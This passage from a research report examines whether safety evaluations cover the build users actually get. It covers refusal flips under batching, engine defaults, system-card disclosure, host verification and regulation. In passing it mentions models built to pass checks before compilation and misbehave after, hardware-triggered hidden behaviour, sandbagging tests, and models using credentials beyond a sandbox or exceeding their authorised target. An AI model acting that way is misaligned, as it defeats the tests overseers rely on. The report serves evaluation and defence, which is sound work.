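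They did not repeat the root-cause tests on JailbreakBench, so it is unknown how much of the 8.9 points came from kernels. Ollama again has the most extreme result, and its hidden defaults are a likely cause. These defaults made the model worse at mathematics and may also have made it worse at carrying out harmful requests. Without Ollama and LMDeploy, the two engines with known hidden defaults, the rates range from 47.1% to 51.8%. The remaining 4.7 points may come from kernels and other optimisations, or from a default that nobody has found. This gap is larger than the noise between repeated runs on these prompts, since the standard deviations across the twelve seeds were about one point for both SGLang and vLLM.

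### Refusals and batch size

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a model's refusals depend on how many other requests the server processes at the same time. It combines four studies, all run at temperature zero.

The first study used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and batch sizes from 1 to 32. Safety prompts included harmful instructions, jailbreaks and questions designed to reveal bias. Control prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. An automatic scorer labelled 31,410 answers. The label changed with the batch in 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the control comparisons, so safety behaviour at first seemed more sensitive to the batch than ability did.

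Kadadekar then had one reviewer read 63 of the apparent flips. Only 17 were real. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as compliance. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at roughly 0.16%, or about one comparison in 600. This is close to the 0.14% for the control questions, which suggests that scoring errors produced much of the apparent difference.

A larger study of 15 models, with 127,224 records, supports that reading. The ratio of safety flips to control flips was 0.94, so safety prompts were in general no more fragile than control prompts. The rate of safety flips ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. A model's alignment method did not predict its rate, although 15 models are too few to rule out a connection. The best predictor was how often batching changed a model's text at all, with a correlation of 0.91.

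The third study kept the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch. It found no overall effect on safety, but it could reliably detect only changes of 4.7 points or more. That is about 30 times the corrected flip rate from the first study, so an effect as small as that rate would have gone unnoticed. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together.

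Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 went from safe to unsafe. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if both directions were equally probable. But Kadadekar combined the flips from three conditions, and they are not independent if the same prompts flipped in more than one condition. The study of 15 models found the opposite tendency, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The direction seems to depend on the models and prompts.

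The last study tested whether kernels were responsible. Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose scores had changed with the batch in the first study and reran them on an H100 with two kinds of kernels. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 of the 55 scores flipped. With batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result for a request no matter how many others run with it, no scores flipped and the text of every answer stayed the same.

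This is good evidence that the kernels caused the flips, rather than some other part of the engine that handles batches. It does not show how common flips are, because Kadadekar chose these prompts for having flipped before. Even so, 33 of them did not flip again with the standard kernels, as one would expect of near-ties, which a different GPU or software version can resolve differently.

The flip rates come from small models, and the 0.16% figure depends on one reviewer's judgment. Kadadekar makes no claim about very large models, GPU clusters or random sampling. He considers switching to fewer bits per number a greater risk than batching.

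### Why 8.9 points and 0.16% do not contradict each other

The two headline results look incompatible at first. If only 0.16% of verdicts changed, the total could not move by more than 0.16 points, but the reported gap is 8.9 points.

But Pape and colleagues replaced the entire engine, including its hidden defaults, while Kadadekar mostly kept the engine and varied the batch. The 8.9 points is also the difference between the highest and lowest of six engines, so it is larger than a typical difference between two.

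The choice of model matters even more. Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 2% of the requests on every engine. The DeepSeek model complied with about half, so many of those requests were probably near its border between refusal and compliance. It also reasons at length before it answers.

As a rough estimate, if a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each of 100 harmful requests and drift changes one token in 10,000, about 39 of the answers diverge. Suppose a diverging answer ends in compliance half the time, whatever the original answer did. This is extreme, but not absurd for a model that complies with half of all requests. About 20 verdicts then change in random directions, which typically shifts the total number of compliant answers by √20, or about 4.5.

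Two engines with correct kernels could therefore differ by four or five points on this test. That is roughly the gap between SGLang and vLLM on JailbreakBench, though no one has shown that drift causes that gap. If the same model refused within its first eight tokens instead, the same rate of drift would change at most 0.08% of the verdicts.

In the calculation, the gap shrinks as the test grows. With 10,000 requests, about 2,000 verdicts would change, but the typical imbalance between the two directions would be 45, or less than half a percentage point. A gap caused by a hidden default or a faulty kernel would not shrink this way, because these push the answers in a particular direction. Drift could explain a difference of a few points on 100 prompts, but it is an unlikely explanation if the difference persists on 10,000.

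Repeated runs in *SafeStart* are consistent with this. To measure the noise in their comparisons, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran seven unmodified mixture-of-experts models with the prompts in a different order, which changes how the engine batches them. Across 84 comparisons on 472 harmful requests, some inside jailbreaks, the compliance rate never changed by more than 2.75 points, or 13 requests. The largest change is much more than 0.16%, but with a jailbreak one of these models complied with 47% of the requests before any change, so it had many borderline cases.

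#### Do single flips matter?

A rate of 0.16% would mean 1,600 changed verdicts in a million comparisons. Even for a service with hundreds of millions of users, this is less alarming than it sounds, because only a small share of their requests are harmful and verdicts change in both directions.

Users can also get different answers without any change of kernels. A service that picks tokens at random will sometimes refuse a borderline request and sometimes comply, and anyone who gets a refusal can try again. Answers to borderline prompts can vary even when the model always picks the most likely token, which should remove this randomness. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), researchers ran jailbreak prompts 49 times each on open models with this setting, and some prompts worked in only some of the runs.

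Drift would be a more serious problem if attackers could find prompts that reliably work on one build and not on another. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search method for prompts that a model handles safely in one number format but not in another. The researchers tested it mainly on bf16 and fp16, with open models such as Llama 3 and Mistral. An evaluator with a fixed list of prompts would be unlikely to find these cases.

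### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

No published test appears to have compared the refusals of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) under different kernels. Nor does any appear to have compared results on dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can help with tasks such as hacking or making weapons. The closest is perhaps OpenAI's check of its coding tool on different types of hardware, but that check measured the quality of the tool's work, and OpenAI did not publish the scores.

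Results from small models are hard to extrapolate to frontier models, where the effect of changing kernels could be larger or smaller. A frontier model may refuse more firmly, which would leave fewer borderline prompts. But it also tends to reason for longer and run on more chips, and both increase the number of answers that diverge.

Dangerous-capability evaluations resemble AIME'24 more than a list of harmful requests, because they often consist of a few dozen long, difficult tasks. If a model writes 100,000 tokens on one task, a drift rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens will almost certainly change its path. One build might then succeed at a task that another fails. Testers can deal with this by running each task many times. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the standard deviation between settings was below two points when they averaged over at least 16 attempts at each AIME'24 problem.

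Running more attempts does not correct the errors caused by hidden defaults, which pose a greater danger here. A tester using Ollama would have concluded that the DeepSeek model solves 62% of the GSM8K problems, but the same weights solve 78% with other software. A similar error in a test of hacking skill would make a model look less dangerous than it is, and anyone who downloaded the weights could recover the missing ability by changing a setting. Outside groups that test open models are the most exposed to this error because they must choose an engine themselves and may not know what the developer used.

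The models in these results were not designed to behave differently in different builds, but researchers have deliberately made others that pass safety checks before compilation and misbehave after it.

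## Do current safety evaluations and rules reach the served build?

Pape and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which researchers used numerical differences between platforms or kernels to activate behaviour hidden in a model. Compiler faults and hidden defaults can also make builds of the same model behave differently, without any attacker. Readers therefore can't tell how well a safety result applies to users unless they know which build was tested.

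AI companies publish a good deal about the weights and safeguards they test, but their summaries include little about the software and chips. The main laws and codes on advanced AI do not clearly require a company to test the served build, or to repeat its tests when only the build changes. Aviation and carmaking have had rules on the same problem for years.

### What do the newest system cards disclose?

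A system card is a developer's published report on its evaluation of a new model. The model tested can differ from the one that users get. Testers may use a different checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. They may switch off safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. They may also use the same weights and safeguards as the released model but run them on a different engine or chip, and only this last case is purely a difference of build.

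Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as one model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity, is for vetted users. Anthropic ran its standard tests of harmful requests on Mythos, so the results probably understate how well Fable's safeguards protect the public.

Version 5.2, released in November 2026, has the same arrangement. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers it. Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 handles biology requests. A user who asks Fable a dangerous question may therefore get an answer from different weights, and no test of Fable's kernels would cover that answer.

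Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. In these tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. For a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training, and therefore different weights. Both choices are sensible because testers want to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but the results do not describe the product.

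Even the text around a prompt can change how a model behaves. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the programming interface without a system prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company adds to each conversation, and the one on claude.ai includes safety advice. The kernels may have been identical in both cases.

Outside testers often work with an unfinished model. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, reports that METR had an early version that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". METR therefore tested a different checkpoint from the released one, but using a stronger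 model makes a test of dangerous capabilities more cautious. Anthropic also mixes checkpoints in its own tests. To look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in Claude Opus 4.6, it sampled 1,000 transcripts from several versions, including two partly trained ones, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

OpenAI's publications contain similar cases. *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol was tested without production safeguards, so the 48% figure does not measure how often the deployed Sol would do it.

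OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment on the company's internal coding traffic. Realistic traffic makes the prompts more like those in deployment, but the kernels may still differ because a simulation may run on other machines or at other batch sizes.

Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro names the hardware and software Google used to train the model: its TPUs and its JAX and ML Pathways frameworks. But a company can serve a model with quite different code from the code it used for training.

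#### Silence about the build

In the summaries of the two cards above, Anthropic names the products and safeguards in its tests but no inference engine, number format or type of chip, so readers cannot tell from them whether the tests covered the served build. After the compiler fault of 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it may well run safety tests there too.

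The missing information matters more as one model name comes to cover several services. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional "fast mode" that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast, at twice the price. Engineers can get this kind of speedup from smaller batches, different hardware, or a small model that drafts several tokens for the large one to check. Any of these can change which kernels run. The fast and normal modes are probably different builds, so a safety result for one may not apply to the other.

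How much this matters depends on the size of the effect. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. Solving most of the tasks required escaping. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1.

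The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% amounts to about four scenarios, and a change in batch size could plausibly produce it. The fall from 21% to 3.1% amounts to more than 300 scenarios, far more than rounding has changed in any published test. Readers can rely on the second comparison without knowing which kernels ran, provided that no hidden default or serious bug affected one of the models.

Outsiders can look for some differences. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested whether different accounts reach different versions of a chatbot. The researchers asked each service the same questions on social bias from three accounts at about the same time, and repeated this three times. Accuracy varied little between accounts, with standard deviations from 0.26 points for Gemini Fast to 1.83 points for ChatGPT Instant, and no difference was statistically significant.

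This is reassuring about large differences in quality, but it provides little evidence about kernels. Two builds can have the same accuracy and still answer individual questions differently, and all three accounts may have reached the same mixture of builds.

### How often do researchers name the engine?

Academic papers are easier to survey than system cards because there are so many more of them. Pape and colleagues, who compared the five engines described earlier, also searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to identify 9,018 papers whose researchers had run an open model themselves. They then checked these for an inference engine named in the text or a list of software in the published code.

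Their counts can be combined as follows:

| What the paper provides | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a list of the software it needs | 3,860 | 42.8% |
| Code without such a list | 1,778 | 19.7% |
| A link to material that they did not inspect for such a list | 663 | 7.4% |
| No usable code, but the text names the engine | 1,000 | 11.1% |
| No usable code, and the text does not name the engine | 1,717 | 19.0% |
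| **All** | **9,018** | **100%** |

Pape and colleagues conclude that researchers rarely report the inference stack, meaning the engine and everything around it. "Rarely" is too strong if a software list counts as reporting, since 43% of the papers include one. But such a list is weak evidence of which build was run. It may not specify the vLLM version, so that someone who installs the software a year later gets different kernels, and it may omit the GPU or the options used. A count of papers that report the full build would be much lower.

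The omission is more serious because there are so many possible engines. Pape and colleagues found 200 in January 2026: 121 that users run themselves, 51 managed services, and 28 routers, which pass requests on to other companies. They recommend that people who run their own engine report its version, the exact model file and number format, the hardware, the handling of the prompt template, and any optimisation settings. Users of managed services can't see most of this, so they should at least report the provider, exact model identifier, date and all the settings they chose.

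This list would fit on half a page of a system card. Developers may have commercial reasons to keep some of it private, such as how they make their models run fast. They could still tell readers whether the build they tested also served users.

### What happens when the developer does not control the build?

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can serve them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open models, lists what may differ between services that use the same model name, including number formats, context windows (the amount of text the model can take in) and safety filters. The developer's safety evaluation may not describe any of these services. A government institute or university that tests the downloaded weights runs yet another build.

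#### The case of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI released an open model called gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Within days Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, compared its performance at different hosts. It ran the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics problems 32 times at each. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, gives the median scores at first and after some hosts had made repairs:

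| Host | First result | 20 August | Known cause of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% | |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | None given |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | None given |
| Google Vertex | | 83.3% | None given |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | Old version of vLLM ignored a setting |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | | Probably a compressed model |

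Parasail's median run was only one of the 30 problems behind the leaders, while Azure's was four behind.

Azure's fault came from an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort users requested, a Microsoft engineer explained. Users can ask gpt-oss for low, medium or high effort. Artificial Analysis had asked for high, but the model always used medium. Microsoft fixed this on all its servers. The fault was a difference of build because the engine version caused it, but it had nothing to do with arithmetic, and the kernels may have been working perfectly.

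CompactifAI is a different case. It sells compressed versions of open models, so its customers probably got different weights.

OpenAI later published a compatibility test and a guide for hosts, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*. One difficulty the guide describes is that the models expect conversations in a special format called harmony.

Differences also appear in security tests. Durner ran security evaluations on the smaller gpt-oss-20b both on an RTX 5090 GPU with Hugging Face's transformers library and on an H100 GPU with vLLM. Some results differed by ten percentage points or more between the two setups. Because Durner changed the GPU and the software together, nobody can tell from the comparison whether kernels or settings caused the differences.

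#### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, has done more than most developers to check how others serve its weights. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* explains that Kimi K2's performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it.

Its original test measures tool calls. A tool call is a message in a fixed format with which a model asks other software to do something, such as search the web. The test sends each host the same set of conversations and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit that includes a version of the test, describes the main score as the F1 of the decision to call a tool:

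F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made. The test separately checks whether each call is in a valid format. A perfect F1 score isn't realistic, because even Moonshot's two official services differed slightly. Out of 4,000 requests, one made 1,286 tool calls and the other made 1,301.

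An engineer tried to match these results with vLLM and recorded the outcome in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. The first attempt produced only 218 valid tool calls. There were three causes:

- vLLM left out a parameter that Kimi's prompt template needed. The prompt then lacked the marker that tells the model to begin its answer, and the model often just continued the text.
- vLLM turned empty messages into lists, which the template printed into the prompt as stray symbols.
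- The model sometimes gave a tool call a slightly unusual identifier. vLLM's parser, which converts the model's text into a tool call, couldn't read it and threw the whole call away.

None of these faults was in a kernel. After the engineer and Moonshot had corrected the template, vLLM produced 1,007 valid calls and 318 invalid ones. Precision was 81.96% and recall 85.24%, which gives an F1 of 83.57%. In many of the invalid calls, the model asked for a tool the user had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with an "Enforcer", which restricts the tokens the model can generate. So even a host with perfect kernels would have behaved differently from the official service.

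Moonshot has since extended the verifier. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the poor results that users reported to wrong sampling settings, such as temperature. Moonshot now enforces the right settings on its own service, and the new verifier checks them at each host before running any other test. But Moonshot also found a marked difference between its service and others on one benchmark, and found in further tests that such differences were widespread.

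The other tests cover tool calls, programming, reading text in images, questions about pictures, and long mathematical answers. The mathematics test, the 2025 AIME, comes closest to testing kernels. Moonshot included it to reveal faults in the cache of intermediate results and damage from low-precision numbers, which short answers can hide. Moonshot's own service averaged 98.4% on it over 32 attempts.

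The whole procedure takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. A commercial host could easily repeat it after every major change. But none of the tests measures safety, so a host could pass all of them and still serve a model that complies with more harmful requests than Moonshot's does.

#### When short tests look normal

A host can also do well on short questions and badly on long tasks. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) compared seven routes to a hosted model. On the GPQA science questions, accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 74.7%, a difference of ten questions, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers then used Terminal-Bench, in which a model completes computer tasks by typing commands.

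One host, DigitalOcean, did much worse than the average of five other routes, except on tasks that needed the fewest requests to the model. The researchers divided the tasks into four groups by how many requests they usually needed. DigitalOcean's success rate was 6.1 points above the average in the group with the fewest requests, and 30.9, 19.1 and 14.6 points below it in the other three.

The gap was not largest for the longest tasks, which suggests that small errors building up over many requests were not the cause. The researchers could not confirm a cause, partly because they had checked the service and run the benchmark at different times. Their statistical measure of how far a service deviated from normal also didn't predict its benchmark scores.

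The explained differences between hosts came mostly from settings, templates and parsers, or different weights. This agrees with the comparison of engines on mathematics problems, where hidden defaults had far larger effects than kernels. It may also be that these causes are easier to find. An engineer can find a missing marker by reading the prompt, but a slightly wrong kernel leaves no trace there. Several of the differences remain unexplained.

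### Do the rules require tests of the served build?

**European Union.** The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its appendix on evaluations calls for external validity, which means that results should be a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. It also asks testers to match the context in which people will use the model, and gives equivalent tools and scaffolding as examples. (Scaffolding is the software that lets a model act as an agent.)

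One could reasonably read the code as requiring companies to test a realistic build. If the served build refuses fewer requests than the tested one, the results are a poor guide to behaviour in use. But the code does not explicitly require tests to use the same engine, number format or chip as the served build, so a company could also read it more narrowly.

The code is clearer about changes to a model. A company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include further training, new tools and more computation per answer. A new set of kernels would count if it materially changed the model's capabilities or behaviour, but the company may not notice such a change unless it repeats its tests. The code also calls for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points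 that the company defines by measures such as time, computation or user access. These evaluations could catch a faulty build, but the code does not name a change of engine or kernels as a trigger.

Within the AI Act itself, Annex XII comes closest to requiring a record of the build. It lists what providers must tell companies that use the model in their own products, including the versions of relevant software, where applicable. It does not link those versions to the ones used in the safety evaluation.

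California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new covered model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They decide whether a modification is substantial, and must explain how they do so in a published framework.

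Most people would probably not call a model substantially modified if its weights are the same and only the compiler is new. A developer could include major build changes in its framework, but SB 53 does not require it to.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. This might have forced them to record the build they tested, since a different engine can change the result. Legislators later amended the act to follow California's law closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

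**NIST.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology cannot impose such duties on AI companies. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests models for the US government, published voluntary draft guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. A record of the engine and number format would fit naturally in such a report.

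These rules also leave a gap for companies that only host open models. SB 53 applies to those who train a frontier model, not to those who only serve one. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of someone else's model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Compiling a model uses no training computation, so a host can replace the engine, kernels and number format without taking over the developer's duty to evaluate the model, even though the developer has no control over the result.

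Companies can already report changes in an addendum to a system card. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* for GPT-6.1 Terra, with new sections on jailbreaks, health and other subjects. A much shorter addendum could report the results of a few repeated safety tests after a large change of build.

### How do aviation and carmaking deal with compilers?

Engineers who write aircraft software have the same basic problem. They review source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled code. Their main standard, DO-178C (2011), divides software into five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident.

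Developers at this level must show that their tests exercise the structure of the code, including every statement and every decision. They may measure this on the source code, but if the compiler adds code that they cannot trace to any source statement, they must verify that code as well.

For example, a compiler may insert a check that an array position exists. The check isn't in the source, so tests could run every source line without ever making it fail. The developers would have to find the inserted instructions and show that they work.

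TorchInductor adds comparable code to mask positions past the end of an array. No line in the PyTorch model corresponds to this code, and a wrong mask can pass tests at regular lengths, as the faulty softmax kernel did. A rule like the one for Level A would require testing the mask at lengths that need it.

DO-178C also covers later changes. If a different compiler or different compiler options change the machine code, earlier test results may no longer be valid, and developers have to plan for new verification. If they move the software to a different processor, they have to repeat the tests of how software and hardware work together. None of the main AI rules addresses such changes as directly.

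#### EASA's guidance on trained models

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has applied these ideas to machine learning. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) distinguishes the trained model from the "inference model", which is the version that runs on the aircraft. The developer should:

1. identify every conversion or optimisation after training, and the software and hardware that perform it;
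2. check that these steps have not harmed the model's behaviour or performance;
3. assess the differences between the training platform and the one that will run the model;
4. test the inference model itself on the test data.

This is almost the same question as whether an evaluation covers the served build, and EASA's answer is to test both versions. A language model's developer could follow the same four steps, with torch.compile as the conversion and refusal rates as one of the results. But EASA's paper is guidance for applicants rather than law, and it was written for much narrower models.

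#### Tool confidence in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in cars, starts from the tool. Carmakers ask whether a fault in a tool, such as a compiler, could introduce an error into a safety-related product or hide one. If it could, they ask how likely they are to prevent or detect the error:

| Confidence of preventing or detecting the error | Tool confidence level | Consequence |
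|---|---|---|
| High | TCL1 | No qualification needed |
| Medium | TCL2 | Qualify the tool |
| Low | TCL3 | Qualify the tool, usually with stricter methods |

A company can qualify a tool by testing it systematically, examining how its makers developed it, or pointing to a good record in earlier use. The qualification holds only for the version, settings and uses the company assessed.

A compiler for AI models can introduce errors, so its level would depend on how likely later tests are to catch them. A company that compared the kernels of every finished build with a reliable reference, on realistic inputs, might justify TCL1. Without such tests, a company would struggle to claim a high chance of detection, since the Claude fault of 2025 got past all of Anthropic's usual checks. Qualifying torch.compile itself would also be difficult, because its developers change it often and existing tools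 have missed many of its faults.

ISO 26262 also allows engineers to test software without using the car's own processor. If they do, they must analyse how the test environment and machine code differ from those in the car, and use that analysis to choose further tests on the real hardware. Under a similar rule, an AI company could test a model in eager mode on a convenient GPU, as long as it knew what differs in production and tested those differences there.

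#### Where the comparison fails

Aircraft software has written requirements with definite right answers, so a test engineer can set the airspeed and compare the output with the required value. No requirement determines whether a model should begin a borderline answer with "I" or "Sure" when both are almost equally likely. Two builds can give opposite answers without either breaking a specification, so a tester has to compare their rates over many prompts and decide how much difference is acceptable.

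Structural coverage is also much less informative for a language model than for ordinary software. In ordinary software, a dangerous action is often behind a branch that tests may fail to reach, so engineers count the branches their tests run. In a dense model (one without separate experts), every token passes through every layer, and a few prompts of different lengths can run nearly every line in the kernels. An evaluation could reach 100% structural coverage without including any harmful requests.

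EASA's last step is also harder to apply to a chatbot. A model that recognises runways has a narrow task, so its developers can collect test images that represent the airports, weather and light in which it will be used. People can ask a chatbot anything, and some look for prompts that the testers left out.

AI systems also change faster than aircraft systems. An aircraft maker can keep the same program and processor for years, which spreads out the cost of an expensive round of tests. An AI company may serve one model on several types of chip, update the engine every few weeks, and replace the model within months. Its servers also switch kernels according to traffic. If every new driver or batch setting required a complete safety evaluation, with expert testers and long agent tasks, companies would have to either stop improving their software or evaluate it inadequately.

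A weaker version of the aviation rule would be practical. When the compiler, engine, number format or chip changes, the company could treat its old safety results as provisional until it has compared the old and new builds on a fixed set of prompts. It could then run the full evaluation only on builds that fail the comparison.

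## How can one measure which kernels an evaluation covered?

A company can find out whether its safety tests ran the code that answers users by recording the kernels in both places and comparing the lists. Kernel coverage is the share of the kernels run in deployment that the evaluation also ran:

coverage by count = kernels run in both / kernels run in deployment

A second version gives more weight to kernels that run often. It counts launches, where one launch is one run of a kernel:

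coverage by launches = deployment launches of kernels that the evaluation also ran / all deployment launches

Suppose deployment runs 400 distinct kernels and the evaluation ran 340 of them. Coverage by count is 340 / 400 = 85%. If the other 60 kernels make up 3% of the launches in deployment, coverage by launches is 97%.

The count is more useful to an engineer looking for untested code. It identifies 60 kernels in which a fault could have escaped the evaluation, and which the engineer can test next. Coverage by launches measures how much of the work done for users ran on code that the evaluation also ran.

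### Why 97% may be less than it seems

At the earlier estimate of about 283 launches per token, a 500-token answer from Qwen-2.5-7B takes more than 140,000 launches. If the evaluation missed a single kernel that runs once per token, it would cover 282 of every 283 launches, or 99.6%, but every answer would still depend on uncovered code. The compiler fault that affected Claude occurred in sampling, which happens once per token.

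It would therefore help to report a third figure, the share of users' requests that ran only covered kernels. In this example it is zero. If the uncovered launches had all come from a few very long documents, the share could be close to 100%.

Launches also differ in how much work they do. In its guide to profiling, vLLM prints a summary of the kernels that took the most GPU time in one test:

| Kernel | Launches | Share of GPU time |
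|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, 128 × 128 × 64 tiles | 17,505 | 46.3% |
| Matrix multiplication, 256 × 128 × 64 tiles | 5,152 | 14.8% |
| Matrix multiplication, 64 × 128 × 64 tiles | 14,280 | 12.1% |
| Matrix multiplication, 64 × 64 × 64 tiles | 33,920 | 9.5% |
| SiLU and multiplication | 18,912 | 5.0% |
| Attention | 21,312 | 4.1% |
| Addition and normalisation | 37,824 | 2.6% |
| Encoding of token positions | 18,912 | 1.9% |
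| Writing to the cache | 18,880 | 0.7% |

Suppose an evaluation ran all of these nine kernels except the second, which has the largest tiles and which a library would probably choose for large batches. Its coverage would be 89% by count, 97% by launches and 85% by time.

### What counts as the same kernel?

The result also depends on when two kernels count as the same. The middle row of this table is the example from above, and the other two rows add equally invented numbers for the same service:

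| Kernels are the same if they share | Run in deployment | Also run in evaluation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 250 | 240 | 96% |
| Machine code | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| Machine code, launch settings and device | 2,000 | 900 | 45% |

Source text is the easiest to compare, but the same text can behave differently on different chips. Zhu and colleagues moved 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to Meta's chip. Some of these kernels masked positions past the end of an array without specifying what value to put there. Some GPUs filled those positions with zeros, but Meta's chip left them uninitialised, which led to wrong numbers. A company that compared only source text would have counted these kernels as covered by an evaluation on GPUs.

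Comparing machine code avoids this mistake, because the two chips need different instructions. It also shows changes from a new assembler or driver. But a kernel with a wrong mask can work at one batch size and fail at another with the same machine code.

The strictest definition therefore adds the device type and the launch settings, such as the number of blocks into which the GPU divides the work. But almost every new batch size then creates a new entry, so coverage looks poor even when the tests were thorough. The main coverage figure should probably be based on machine code, with the stricter count as a supplement.

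An operation's name does not reliably identify the kernel that ran. vLLM's *torch.compile integration* includes an autotuning log for the multiplication of an 8 × 2,048 matrix by a 2,048 × 3,072 matrix. It lists ten candidate kernels, nine from one Triton template and one from a library. The two fastest took 0.0130 and 0.0134 milliseconds, close enough that autotuning could select different kernels on two servers. A record that lists only "matrix multiplication" would not show the difference. vLLM leaves this tuning off by default because it can take minutes.

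Identical code in different layers should count once. For a small Llama model, vLLM splits the graph at each attention step and compiles the 17 resulting pieces. The 15 middle pieces share the same code, so only three pieces are distinct. If each piece counted separately, the middle one would count 15 times, and coverage could look high even if the evaluation missed the first or last piece.

### How can engineers record the kernels?

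#### Compiler logs

Setting the variable TORCH_TRACE before starting vLLM produces a log of every stage of compilation, and the tool tlparse turns the log into web pages that show the fused kernels. PyTorch recommends tlparse for large models. For small examples, it recommends another setting, TORCH_LOGS, which can print the generated code and the compiler's fusion decisions.

These logs list the kernels that the compiler wrote, whether or not they ran. tritonparse, a tool for Triton kernels, can also record kernel launches. The logs also leave out important code. In vLLM, the compiled graph ends before the output layer and sampling, so a log of that graph would not include the step in which Claude's fault occurred or the code inside the attention step.

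Developers may not want to give outside evaluators the trace log, which PyTorch warns contains all of the model's code, though not its weights. They could instead share a hash of each kernel, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. The evaluators could then check which kernels match without reading any of them.

#### Caches and hashes

vLLM stores compiled code in a folder whose name comes from a hash of the settings, PyTorch's configuration and the model's source files. The stored code is in binary form by default, but an option makes it readable. Other tools can use such files too. AMD's *Triton kernel performance model in TraceLens* describes how to extract each generated kernel's original operators, array sizes and number formats from torch.compile's cache.

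Matching folder names do not prove that two builds have the same kernels, because the hash describes only what went into the compiler, and autotuning can produce different kernels from the same input. According to vLLM's source code, the hash of the compilation settings deliberately ignores everything after the model's last layer, so it again excludes sampling. vLLM's developers also admit that their cache is "not always correct", usually because the hash omits a relevant factor. A server may then load code that no longer fits its settings.

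Hashes can also differ when the GPU kernels are identical. With PyTorch versions before 2.12, turning on vLLM's debug messages also turns on extra checks of array sizes, and the setting for these checks is part of the hash. An evaluator who turns on debugging to record the kernels would therefore get a different hash. Hashing the machine code itself avoids these problems.

#### Profiler traces

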